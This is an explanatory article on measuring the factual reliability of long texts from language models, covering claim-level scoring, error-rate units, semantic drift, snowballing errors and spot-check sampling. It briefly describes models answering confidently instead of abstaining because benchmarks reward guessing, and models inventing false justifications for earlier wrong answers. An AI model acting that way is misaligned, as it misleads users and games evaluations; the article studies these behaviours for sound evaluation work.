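# How to evaluate the factual reliability of long texts written by language models

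## What it means for a long text to be reliable

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them for biographies, research reports and legal memos, and a single answer may contain dozens or hundreds of statements of fact. Some may be wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as smoothly as the right ones. Evaluating the factual reliability of a long text means finding out how many of its statements are supported by some body of evidence, and how far that result applies to other texts from the same model.

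### How a language model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step tests whether the sentence is true. After "born in", for example, a wrong town can have a high probability because it fits the patterns in the training data. Training data also contain mistakes and fiction, and *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, notes that models absorb these without any explicit mechanism for separating truth from falsehood. Many current systems search the web before they answer and add the results to the text on which each new token depends. This reduces errors, but the process still doesn't include a test for truth.

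*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for the errors. It rejects word-by-word writing as the cause, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. It shows that, under conditions that models roughly meet after their initial training, a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would help with this classification. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of birthday facts.

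Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that always answers scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. Researchers use the term "abstention" for declining to answer or to state a detail. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

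### An invented biography

A short question has one answer to mark. A long text has many, and a single mark of right or wrong hides most of what a reader needs to know. Take this biography of an engineer who never existed, written as a model might write it:

> Ilse Varga was a Hungarian bridge engineer, born in Szeged in 1921. She studied at the Technical University of Budapest and designed the Karas Bridge, which opened in 1958 and won the Kessler Medal. She disliked lecturing. Suspension bridges hang their decks from cables.

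The text makes ten statements. Suppose that an encyclopedia has an entry on Varga, and that the facts are as follows.

| Statement | Encyclopedia entry | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Varga was Hungarian | agrees | true |
| Varga was a bridge engineer | agrees | true |
| Varga was born in Szeged | agrees | false: the birth register has Makó |
| Varga was born in 1921 | gives 1912 | false |
| Varga studied at the Technical University of Budapest | agrees | true |
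| Varga designed the Karas Bridge | agrees | true |
| The Karas Bridge opened in 1958 | no mention | true: city records confirm it |
| The Karas Bridge won the Kessler Medal | no mention | false: no such medal exists |
| Varga disliked lecturing | no mention | unknown: no record either way |
| Suspension bridges hang their decks from cables | not consulted | true, but irrelevant to Varga |

Marking the whole biography wrong because of the birth year would give it the same score as a text in which everything is invented. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), on which many later evaluations build, illustrates the problem with two generated biographies. Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% in the other, but all-or-nothing marking gives both a zero. Marking each sentence right or wrong has the same problem. In the paper's biographies from an early version of ChatGPT,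 the average sentence held 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, as the second sentence about Varga does.

### Claims, support and truth

A claim is one statement in a text that someone can check on its own. Some papers call it an "atomic fact". A claim is supported when the evidence consulted backs it, and it is true when it matches the world. A claim can be one without being the other. In the Varga table, the claim that she was born in Szeged is supported but false, while the claim about the 1958 opening is true but unsupported.

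Min and colleagues deliberately measure whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. They argue that evaluators should name a source readers trust and check claims against it, because sources conflict and nobody has a complete list of truths. Their own data show the drawbacks of this choice. They re-examined 30 claims from Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web, which human annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. Three of those verdicts were annotation errors. In one, the annotator had missed that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because the fact appears on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper and not on the page about Arbore. In another of the 30 cases, Wikipedia contradicted itself about how many awards Sajid Nadiadwala had won for the film *Kick*.

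"Unsupported" also covers two different situations. The entry contradicts the claim about Varga's birth year, but it has no evidence either way on whether she disliked lecturing. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for repairing long answers, separates these cases by labeling each claim true, false or unverified. If an evaluation merges them, readers can't tell whether a model gets things wrong or merely goes beyond what the source covers.

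A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Some researchers define the word more narrowly than others, which changes the count. The Varga biography contains five hallucinations if we count every claim that is false or unsupported, four if we count only claims that the encyclopedia does not support, and three if we count only false claims. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents something, such as the Kessler Medal or a court case. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates fabrication from factual inconsistency, where a text contradicts established knowledge, as the wrong birth year does. Misgrounding means citing a real source for something it does not contain. If the biography had cited the encyclopedia for the 1958 opening, the citation would be misgrounded even though the claim is true. *Hallucination-Free?*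 (2024), a study of legal research tools, also uses "misgrounding" for citing a source that does not govern the case at hand.

Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that are supported. In the Varga example, it is five out of ten, or 50%. Excluding the irrelevant claim about suspension bridges raises it to five out of nine, or 56%. Excluding irrelevant claims can also change published results substantially. The label counts that Min and colleagues report match their scores only if irrelevant claims are included in the total. Without those claims, ChatGPT's precision would rise from 58% to roughly 65%, and Perplexity AI's from 71.5% to about 85%.

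Measuring precision alone rewards brevity, since a biography that said only "Ilse Varga was Hungarian" would score 100%. Factual recall accounts for omissions by measuring what share of the facts needed in a good answer the text includes. Suppose a good short biography of Varga needs ten facts: her nationality, profession, year of birth, university, the Karas Bridge, two later bridges, a textbook, a professorship and the year of her death. The text gets four of them right, so its recall is 40%, while the one-line version's is 10%. Such a list rarely exists for real topics, so *Long-form factuality in large language models* instead uses a preferred number of supported facts, K, to calculate F1@K, a score that combines precision and recall.

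### Faithfulness and accuracy

Suppose a user pastes in the encyclopedia entry and asks for a summary. The summary should then be both faithful, meaning it agrees with the supplied document, and accurate, meaning it agrees with the world. Repeating the entry's false claim "born in Szeged" would be faithful but inaccurate, while adding the 1958 opening, which is true but not in the entry, would be accurate but unfaithful.

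*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces much of the confusion in the field to the fact that most definitions assume some source of truth without naming it. It proposes stating what counts as true for the task, which part of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For example, a summary should be checked against the document it summarizes, while an answer to an open question, given without a document, should be checked against facts about the world.

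Some researchers instead check a text against the model's training data. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, does this for what it calls extrinsic hallucination and treats factuality separately. By that standard, a model that repeats an error from its training data has not hallucinated, although the reader is still misled. Researchers also disagree on what "extrinsic" means. *Hallucination to Truth* uses it for added information that the provided evidence cannot verify, which would include the 1958 date in the summary. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so the date would not count. The choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, so hallucination rates based on different definitions are not comparable even when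 the prompts and models match.

### Three error rates

Even when evaluators agree on what counts as an error, they still have to choose the unit over which to calculate an error rate. Suppose someone asks a model for biographies of four people, three times each, and receives twelve answers containing ten claims each.

| Prompt | Wrong claims in the three answers | Wrong claims | Answers with an error | Ever wrong? |
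|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | no |
| Person B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Person C | 0, 2, 0 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Person D | 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| All | | 6 of 120 (5%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The same outputs have a claim-level rate of 5%, a response-level rate of 42% and a prompt-level rate of 75%. The claim-level rate is useful to a reader who wants to rely on one detail, and the response-level rate to someone about to publish a whole answer unchecked. The prompt-level rate matters when many people will ask the same thing, but it means little unless the number of answers sampled per prompt is also reported, because sampling more answers can only raise it. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.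 A single query would have shown that the model was wrong, but not that its answer varied.

The chance that a response contains an error depends on both the error rate of its claims and the number of claims it makes. If each claim had the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% and fifty claims, that comes to 64%. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, but longer answers are still more likely to contain an error. A model's claims can therefore become more accurate while the share of its responses with an error barely changes. For example, GPT-5.5 made more claims per response than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct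 than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often.

Claim-level and response-level error rates are also harder to compare when they count errors of different severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts minor and major errors in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for gpt-5-thinking, against 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3. The two gpt-5-thinking rates are misleadingly close, because its answers averaged about seven and a half claims, and at that length a 4.5% claim-level rate with independent errors would leave some error in roughly 29% of answers. Leaving out minor errors must explain part of the gap between 29% and 4.8%, and errors clustering in the same answers may explain more. OpenAI's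 *Introducing GPT-5.2*, however, describes claim-level rates as far lower than response-level ones, as this arithmetic would suggest.

The prompts matter as much as the denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as a hallucination if it contains any error, and takes its prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI expects error rates on such prompts to be much higher than in ordinary use. A reader who sees only the percentage would not know how errors were counted or where the prompts came from. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement for the same model changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did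 not give the number of test items, without which nobody outside the company can judge whether a change of two points is noise.

### The measuring process

The evaluator first chooses prompts that resemble the intended use, then generates answers and records the model, its settings and whether it could search. The evaluator then splits each answer into claims, a step called decomposition. Some claims also need decontextualization, which means rewriting them so they can stand alone. For example, "She disliked lecturing" becomes "Ilse Varga disliked lecturing". A verifier, who may be a person or a program, compares each claim with a reference source such as Wikipedia, web search or a case-law database, and decides whether the source supports it. The evaluator combines the verdicts into a score and estimates how much that score would change with other prompts, new answers or a different verifier.

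Min and colleagues did most of this by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and removed the cases where a system declined to answer. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on the system. Companies now use models to check claims. For the GPT-5 figures on real conversations, OpenAI used a grading model with web access, whose verdicts matched those of human checkers 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Still, the 25% disagreement rate is much larger than the 4.5% error rate measured for the best model in that test.

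## Why a correct opening does not establish that the rest is correct

A long answer can still be likely to contain an error after a reader has checked the beginning and found no mistakes. In the fifty-claim text from the previous section, each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, which makes the chance of at least one error 63.6%. If the first ten claims turn out to be correct, the chance of at least one error in the other forty is still 55.4% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The chance falls by only about eight points because the errors are independent, so the checks rule out errors in the first ten claims without making the other forty any more likely to be correct.

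Nobody knows the error rate in advance, and ten correct claims are only weak evidence about it. If a model got 26% of its claims wrong, ten random claims would all be correct about one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 26% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Ten correct claims make a higher rate implausible, but they are compatible with any lower rate. For a single text of exactly fifty claims, the bound is slightly lower, at eleven wrong claims (22%), because the ten checked claims are part of the fifty.

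Both bounds assume that the reader picked the ten claims at random, but opening claims are not a random sample. A biography tends to start with nationality and profession, which are easy to get right, and to give dates, prizes and relatives later. But errors also cluster. If the start of a biography is correct, the model may be accurate about that person in general, which would make a correct opening stronger evidence than the bounds indicate. Researchers have to check whole texts and record where the errors fall to find out which effect is stronger.

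### The semantic drift score

In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured "semantic drift" in biographies. They use the term for a text's growing loss of relevance, coherence or truthfulness as it moves away from its subject. Their score captures one pattern, in which correct claims come first and incorrect ones follow.

To compute it, an evaluator writes down the claims in order and gives each a 1 if the reference source supports it and a 0 if not. The evaluator then tries every place where the list could be cut in two. For each cut, the score is the average of two shares: the share of supported claims before it and the share of unsupported claims after it. The drift score of the text is the highest of these averages. For a text of *N* claims, cut after claim *k*, with at least *m* claims on each side:

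> drift score = the maximum over *k* of ½ × [(supported claims among the first *k*) ÷ *k* + (unsupported claims among the rest) ÷ (*N* − *k*)], where *k* runs from *m* to *N* − *m*

The drift point is the cut that gives the maximum. For example, a text might have ten claims labelled 1111101000, with *m* set to 2.

| Cut after claim | Supported before the cut | Unsupported after the cut | Average |
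|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.88 |

Cuts after claims two and three score 0.75 and 0.79. The cut after claim seven scores highest, at about 0.93, so it marks the drift point and its score is the drift score. A perfect score of 1 would require every supported claim to come before every unsupported one.

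The minimum segment length, *m*, keeps one or two claims from deciding the result. Without it, a text with nine supported claims followed by one unsupported claim would score a perfect 1, because the evaluator could split the text just before the last claim. With *m* set to 2, the same text scores 0.75.

Taking the maximum tends to inflate the score. If the claims were in random order, a single cut fixed in advance would score 0.5 on average, but the best of many cuts usually scores higher. Even the alternating sequence 1010101010, which has no drift, scores 0.62. A permutation test shows how much of a score the search for the best cut could produce by itself. The evaluator shuffles the labels many times, finds the best cut after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the original ones.

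The example's six supported and four unsupported claims can be arranged in 210 orders. Only seven of these score 0.93 or higher, so a random order would score that high about 3% of the time. A score of 0.78 would mean much less in a text this short, because 59 of the 210 orders (28%) score at least that high.

### Where the biographies went wrong

Spataru and colleagues generated 500 biographies with Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023. Following the method of Min and colleagues, they used another version of Llama 2 to split the texts into claims and check them against Wikipedia. The average drift score was 0.78. Eight other models, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.76 and 0.79, although their factual precision ranged from 25% to 54%.

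For the Llama 2 70B texts that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, the researchers shuffled each text's labels 1,000 times. The average probability of an equal or higher score was below 0.02 according to the paper's main text, but below 0.02%, a hundred times lower, according to the appendix. Testing only high-scoring texts lowers this average, but even the higher figure is convincing, because the most extreme 40% of texts would average about 0.2 if the order of claims were random.

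The drift is real, but a text with a fully supported opening and a remainder that is 56% unsupported also scores 0.78, so that score doesn't show that the typical text is mostly right up to some point and mostly wrong after it. Llama 2 70B's claims were 55% unsupported overall, so a few easy opening claims followed by the model's ordinary mixture of right and wrong would produce about the same score. The drift points suggest that this happened often. In 37% of the texts, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims, which in a text of average length means the first four or five. Only 34 of the 500 biographies had ten supported claims before the first unsupported one.

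The researchers found no correlation between the length of a text and its drift score or the relative position of its drift point, so a reader can't assume that a short biography ends before the errors begin. The change isn't always easy to notice either. One biography of the actor Matthew Perry moved smoothly from his parents and schools to his studies at the University of Southern California, but he had only intended to enroll there and never did.

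Because these biographies drift, cutting them short makes them more accurate. Spataru and colleagues measured how much could be gained with an oracle, a procedure that uses information no real system has. Their oracle used the label of every claim to stop each text at its drift point, which raised factual precision from 44.6% to 81.7%. However, the average text shrank from 44 claims to 10, losing 58% of the supported claims along with 92% of the unsupported ones. Some of the gain is also built in, because the labels used to set the stopping point are the same ones used to calculate precision.

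A rule that a real system could use did less well. It ended the text as soon as the end-of-text token was among the five most probable next tokens. This preserved about as many supported claims as the oracle did, but precision reached only 58.0%. Stopping when repeated samples began to disagree gave 67.6% precision for texts of similar length.

All these figures measure whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and this matters more for late claims than for early ones. Checking the invented biography of Ilse Varga against the encyclopedia gives the labels 1110110000 and a drift score of 0.92. But one of the four unsupported claims at the end, that the bridge opened in 1958, is true, and the encyclopedia doesn't mention it. Texts often move from basic facts to details that a reference source omits, so some measured drift may come from gaps in the source.

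### Newer models and other kinds of text

The models in that study are now old, but later work with different designs has mostly found the same direction of change.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 small open models 600 long questions, each asking for five facts about one topic. The models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1%. After four correct answers in a row, they got the fifth right 57% of the time, nearly double the overall rate. A correct opening was therefore evidence that the next answer would be correct, but that answer was still wrong 43% of the time.

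Neither result shows that position itself causes errors. A model that is reliable on a topic will produce long correct streaks even if no answer influences the next, and the topics ranged from some of Wikipedia's most-viewed pages to some of its least-viewed. The paper also doesn't describe shuffling the five questions. If the model that wrote them from Wikipedia articles tended to put easier facts first, that alone would make accuracy fall with position. Asking for the same five facts in different orders would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

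Summaries offer another test, because the source document contains everything the model needs. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. For Llama 3.1 8B summarizing Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. On a set of news articles, scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't inherent to summaries. Mistral 7B's scores, however, stayed roughly flat, and for some document lengths its first fifth scored lowest.

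The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), which tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with long answers that a computer can check exactly, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output. Here too, the models were more accurate early in an answer than late. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was correct only about half the time. Exact checking removes doubt about the verifier or the reference source, but the tasks involve computing answers rather than recalling facts, so the size of the effect may be different in biographies or reports.

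### How one error leads to another

Each new token depends on the text so far, including any mistakes in it. A model that has written a wrong birthplace may go on to write about a childhood there. This suggests that some later errors result from earlier ones, and researchers have tried to test this directly.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step. They asked 500 questions of each of three types: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were often wrong, and then gave a false justification. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the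 researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it isn't. Overall, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Zhang and colleagues call this "snowballing". On their account, the model produces a false justification because it has already given an answer and the most probable continuation is one that fits, not because it lacks the knowledge. But the figures of 67% and 87% may overstate the models' knowledge. All the numbers in the prime test were prime, so the right answer to every follow-up question about a factor was no, and a model that tended to answer no would do well without any calculation.

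Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. They got every senator question right and at most 10% of the prime questions wrong. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, a mistake in an early step of the reasoning led to others.

Those questions were built to force an early commitment. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) instead put 200 ordinary factual questions from SimpleQA to three models. They found 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the first wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so shorter answers don't explain the drop.

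The researchers added two controls that weaken this apparently strong support for snowballing. First, they inserted a different wrong fact instead of the correct one. In the 97 cases where the model continued after both replacements, 54.6% of answers had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Second, they asked each question again on its own, and the models answered only 2 of 111 correctly, so in nearly every case the models had no correct answer to suppress for the sake of consistency.

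Sadi and colleagues leave open two explanations for why the later errors disappeared. The later claims may have depended on the original mistake, so that replacing it prevented them, or they may have been separate inventions that the new wording happened to make less likely. The selection of answers gives the second explanation some support, because the researchers kept only answers in which more claims had built on the first mistake. Almost any new continuation would look better by comparison. Generating several new continuations from the *original* wrong fact would show how much of the 44-point drop is due to this selection. The experiment lacks this comparison because the models always took the most probable token and would have repeated the same continuation.

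Amit and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of an earlier mistake. In one of their tasks, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G, so a wrong letter doesn't change what the next one should be. The researchers edited the model's earlier output and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the model's accuracy by more than correcting errors raised it. Errors anywhere in the earlier output mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters. Length also had a separate effect, almost all of it within about the first 67 letters.

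In this task, unlike in the factual questions, the correctness of the earlier text did matter. This may be because each letter the model has written is also an example of the rule it should follow, which is not true of a birthplace or a date. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on long factual texts about subjects the model knows well, where the snowballing Zhang and colleagues describe would be most likely to appear.

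Snowballing does not explain the errors that matter most to a reader who has checked the opening and found it correct. If the first ten claims are correct, there is no early error to spread, so any later errors must have another cause. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) suggests that a model may run out of facts it knows well and use ones it is less sure of. Some evidence for this kind of explanation comes from image captions.

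### Errors in the middle

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found that three image-captioning models invented objects more often toward the end of a caption, mentioning things that weren't in the picture. When the researchers cropped each image to about a third of its area, leaving less to describe, the invented objects appeared earlier. They also appeared earlier when the prompt included two sentences of description and asked for other details. Length alone would not explain either shift.

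In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), human annotators judged more than 90,000 sentences from captions by ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences, rather than at the end, and became less common again after the sixth. The researchers' explanation is that the first sentence usually gives an overview, the next few add details such as colors and positions, and the last ones often make general closing remarks. The study also counted any error in a sentence, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted only invented objects.

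A report with an introduction, a detailed middle and a general conclusion is structured much like these captions, so its opening and ending could both be correct while the middle is full of mistakes. A sentence's role in the text may predict errors better than its position.

Saito and colleagues also found a bias in automatic checking. They asked models to score the accuracy of single caption sentences without showing where each one came from in the caption. The models gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning, whether those sentences were right or wrong. If programs that check text against Wikipedia have the same bias, they will miss early errors and make drift look stronger than it is. Spataru and colleagues relied on such a program. Its scores for whole biographies correlated closely with scores based on human work (0.94), but it could still be biased toward early claims.

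### Choosing claims for a spot check

A reader who can check only some of the claims in a text has to decide which ones. Suppose a text has fifty claims, five of them wrong, and the reader has time to check ten. The table gives the chance of finding at least one error.

| Claims checked | All errors in claims 41–50 | All errors in claims 11–20 | One error in each block of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten | 0% | 0% | 100% |
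| The last ten | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ten at random | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Two at random from each block of ten | 78% | 78% | 67% |

Checking only the end works very well if the text becomes less accurate as it goes on, but it misses every error if the errors are in the middle. Checking claims chosen at random from the whole text works equally well wherever the errors are. Choosing the same number of claims at random from each part of the text works better when errors are clustered and only slightly worse when they are spread out. This is the best default for a single text because errors tend to cluster, but not always in the same place.

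Within each part, the reader has to number the claims and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check, because people who choose by eye tend to pick claims that are interesting or easy to look up. If a chosen claim is hard to check, the reader should record it as unresolved. Swapping it for an easier one would make the text look more reliable than it is.

Checking mostly the part of a text you trust least is fine for finding errors, but the raw result then exaggerates the error rate of the whole text. Suppose a text makes fifty claims. A reader checks two of the first forty and finds both correct, then checks eight of the last ten and finds four wrong. Four errors in ten checks suggests an error rate of 40%. Weighting each part by its number of claims gives an estimate of no errors in the first forty and about five in the last ten, or 10% overall. This estimate is still rough,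 because two checks are very few for forty claims.

A reader who finds an error should also check the claims that depend on it. If a biography names the wrong university, the teachers and classmates it mentions may also be wrong. The estimated error rate should exclude these extra checks, since the reader chose those claims because they were likely to be wrong.

Spot checks are much better at detecting an unreliable text than at confirming a reliable one. If five of fifty claims are wrong, checking 22 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one is wrong, the reader would need to check 48 for the same chance. Anyone who cannot accept even one error, such as a lawyer filing a brief, must check every claim that matters.

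## How error rates vary with length and topic

The same model can get one claim in fifty wrong when it describes a virus in 100 words and one in ten wrong when it writes a 500-word biography. Both length and topic contribute to the difference, but topic matters more over the lengths researchers have tested.

### The effect of length

The most controlled test of length comes from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. They asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' study, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. For each subject, the prompts differed only in the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. The model always output the most probable token, which removed noise from random sampling.

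A program split each text into claims and checked each one against a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support a claim, the program searched Google, and if it found no support there either, it counted the claim as an error. On 786 claims from biographies, its verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators 89% of the time.

Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. A longer text also contains more claims, so the number of errors increases more than these small declines suggest. In one of the later experiments, the biographies averaged about 60 claims after the first sentence. The table is based on an assumed 12 claims per 100 words, or 60 in a 500-word text.

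| Text | Assumed claims | Share wrong | Expected wrong claims | Chance of at least one error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, 100 words | 12 | 5.5% | 0.7 | 49% |
| Biography, 200 words | 24 | 7.8% | 1.9 | 86% |
| Biography, 500 words | 60 | 9.5% | 5.7 | over 99% |
| Other subject, 100 words | 12 | 1.9% | 0.2 | 21% |
| Other subject, 500 words | 60 | 3.1% | 1.9 | 85% |

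The share of claims that are wrong is 1.7 times as high in the longest biographies as in the shortest, but the number of wrong claims is more than eight times as high. Assuming a different number of claims per word would change all the expected counts by the same factor. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because errors cluster in the biographies of obscure people.

In the table, going from 100 to 200 words adds 12 claims and about 1.2 errors, a rate of 10%. Going from 200 to 500 adds 36 claims and about 3.8 errors, a rate of 11%. Everything after the first 100 words therefore seems to have about the same error rate. The later experiment found a similar pattern by position within the texts. The evidence supported 97.1% of claims in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. As with many of the drifting biographies in the previous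 section, this looks more like an easy opening followed by a harder remainder than a steady decline.

A verifier that disagrees with people on 11% of claims can still detect a four-point fall if it makes the same mistakes at every length, but that may not be true here. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to find in a single Google search, so part of the fall may reflect missing evidence rather than false statements. The size of the fall for the other subjects is also less certain, because under the same assumption the 140 short texts contain only about 32 errors in total.

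### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, using only the biographies.

The first was error propagation, in which early mistakes cause later ones. The researchers labeled each claim 0 if the evidence supported it and 1 if not, then computed the autocorrelation of the labels, which is the correlation between each claim's label and that of the claim a fixed number of places later. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight places apart.

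Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but it isn't negligible for the next claim. If 9.5% of claims are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means a claim is wrong about 19% of the time after a wrong one and about 9% of the time after a correct one. Some of the correlation may come from how the program splits sentences into claims, rather than from one error leading to another. Neighboring claims often come from the same sentence, so a single mistaken phrase can produce two wrong claims.

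The researchers also falsified the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue from there. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The edits cut the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong detail in the opening therefore did little harm to the accuracy of what followed. But the edits left most claims in the first sentence true, and very little in an actor's biography depends on his exact birth date, so giving him the wrong profession would have been a harder test.

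The second explanation was that models become less accurate as the text before each new token grows. The researchers asked for a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then a 200-word section on the person's career, and scored only the career section. Its precision was 92.5% after 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. After a section on personal life, it was 92.5% at about 150 words and 92.8% at 450. A few hundred extra words made no clear difference. The experiment did not cover reports of several thousand words, where a length effect would be more likely to show.

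The third explanation, which the paper calls "facts exhaustion", is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and turns to less certain details when it has to keep writing. To test this, the researchers had the model write either 400 words about one part of a person's life or 200 words about each of two parts. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same parts equally and differed only in how much each text said about a part.

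Texts about two parts of a person's life were more precise than texts about one in every pairing, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Precision was 88.3% with two parts and 86.0% with one for early life and career, and 85.4% and 82.5% for early life and personal life. If the first half of each 400-word text about one part was as precise as the 200-word sections, the second half must have been about 84% precise in the first pairing and 80% in the second.

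### How far the explanation holds

The comparison is good evidence that asking for more about the same subject produces less accurate claims, but less direct evidence that the model has run out of facts it knows. In one of the paper's examples, a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly states that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version had dated his term there from February 2010, so the error came from changing a fact already in the shorter text rather than from adding a new one.

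The verifier may also run out of evidence at about the point where the model runs out of knowledge. Few people's childhoods are well documented online, so 400 words about one will probably include claims that a Google search can neither confirm nor refute. The program counts these as errors. Separating contradicted claims from claims without evidence would show how much of the decline is actual mistakes.

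Another experiment found a loss of accuracy that facts exhaustion can't explain. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took the five-part questions described in the previous section and also asked for each fact separately. Almost all of their 16 models were more accurate on the separate questions. Both versions asked for the same facts, so the models couldn't have moved on to more obscure ones. These were small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones may be better at handling several requests at once. Still, the cause of the decline may depend on the model.

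Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the primary cause of the decline. Their results support the narrower conclusion that, in GPT-4o's biographies of up to about 500 words, the choice of what to write about matters more than earlier mistakes or the amount of preceding text. They tested one model and note that models which follow length instructions less closely might behave differently. The model also wrote from memory. A system that searches the web can find new facts as it writes, which might delay or prevent the decline.

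### Studies that found no such effect

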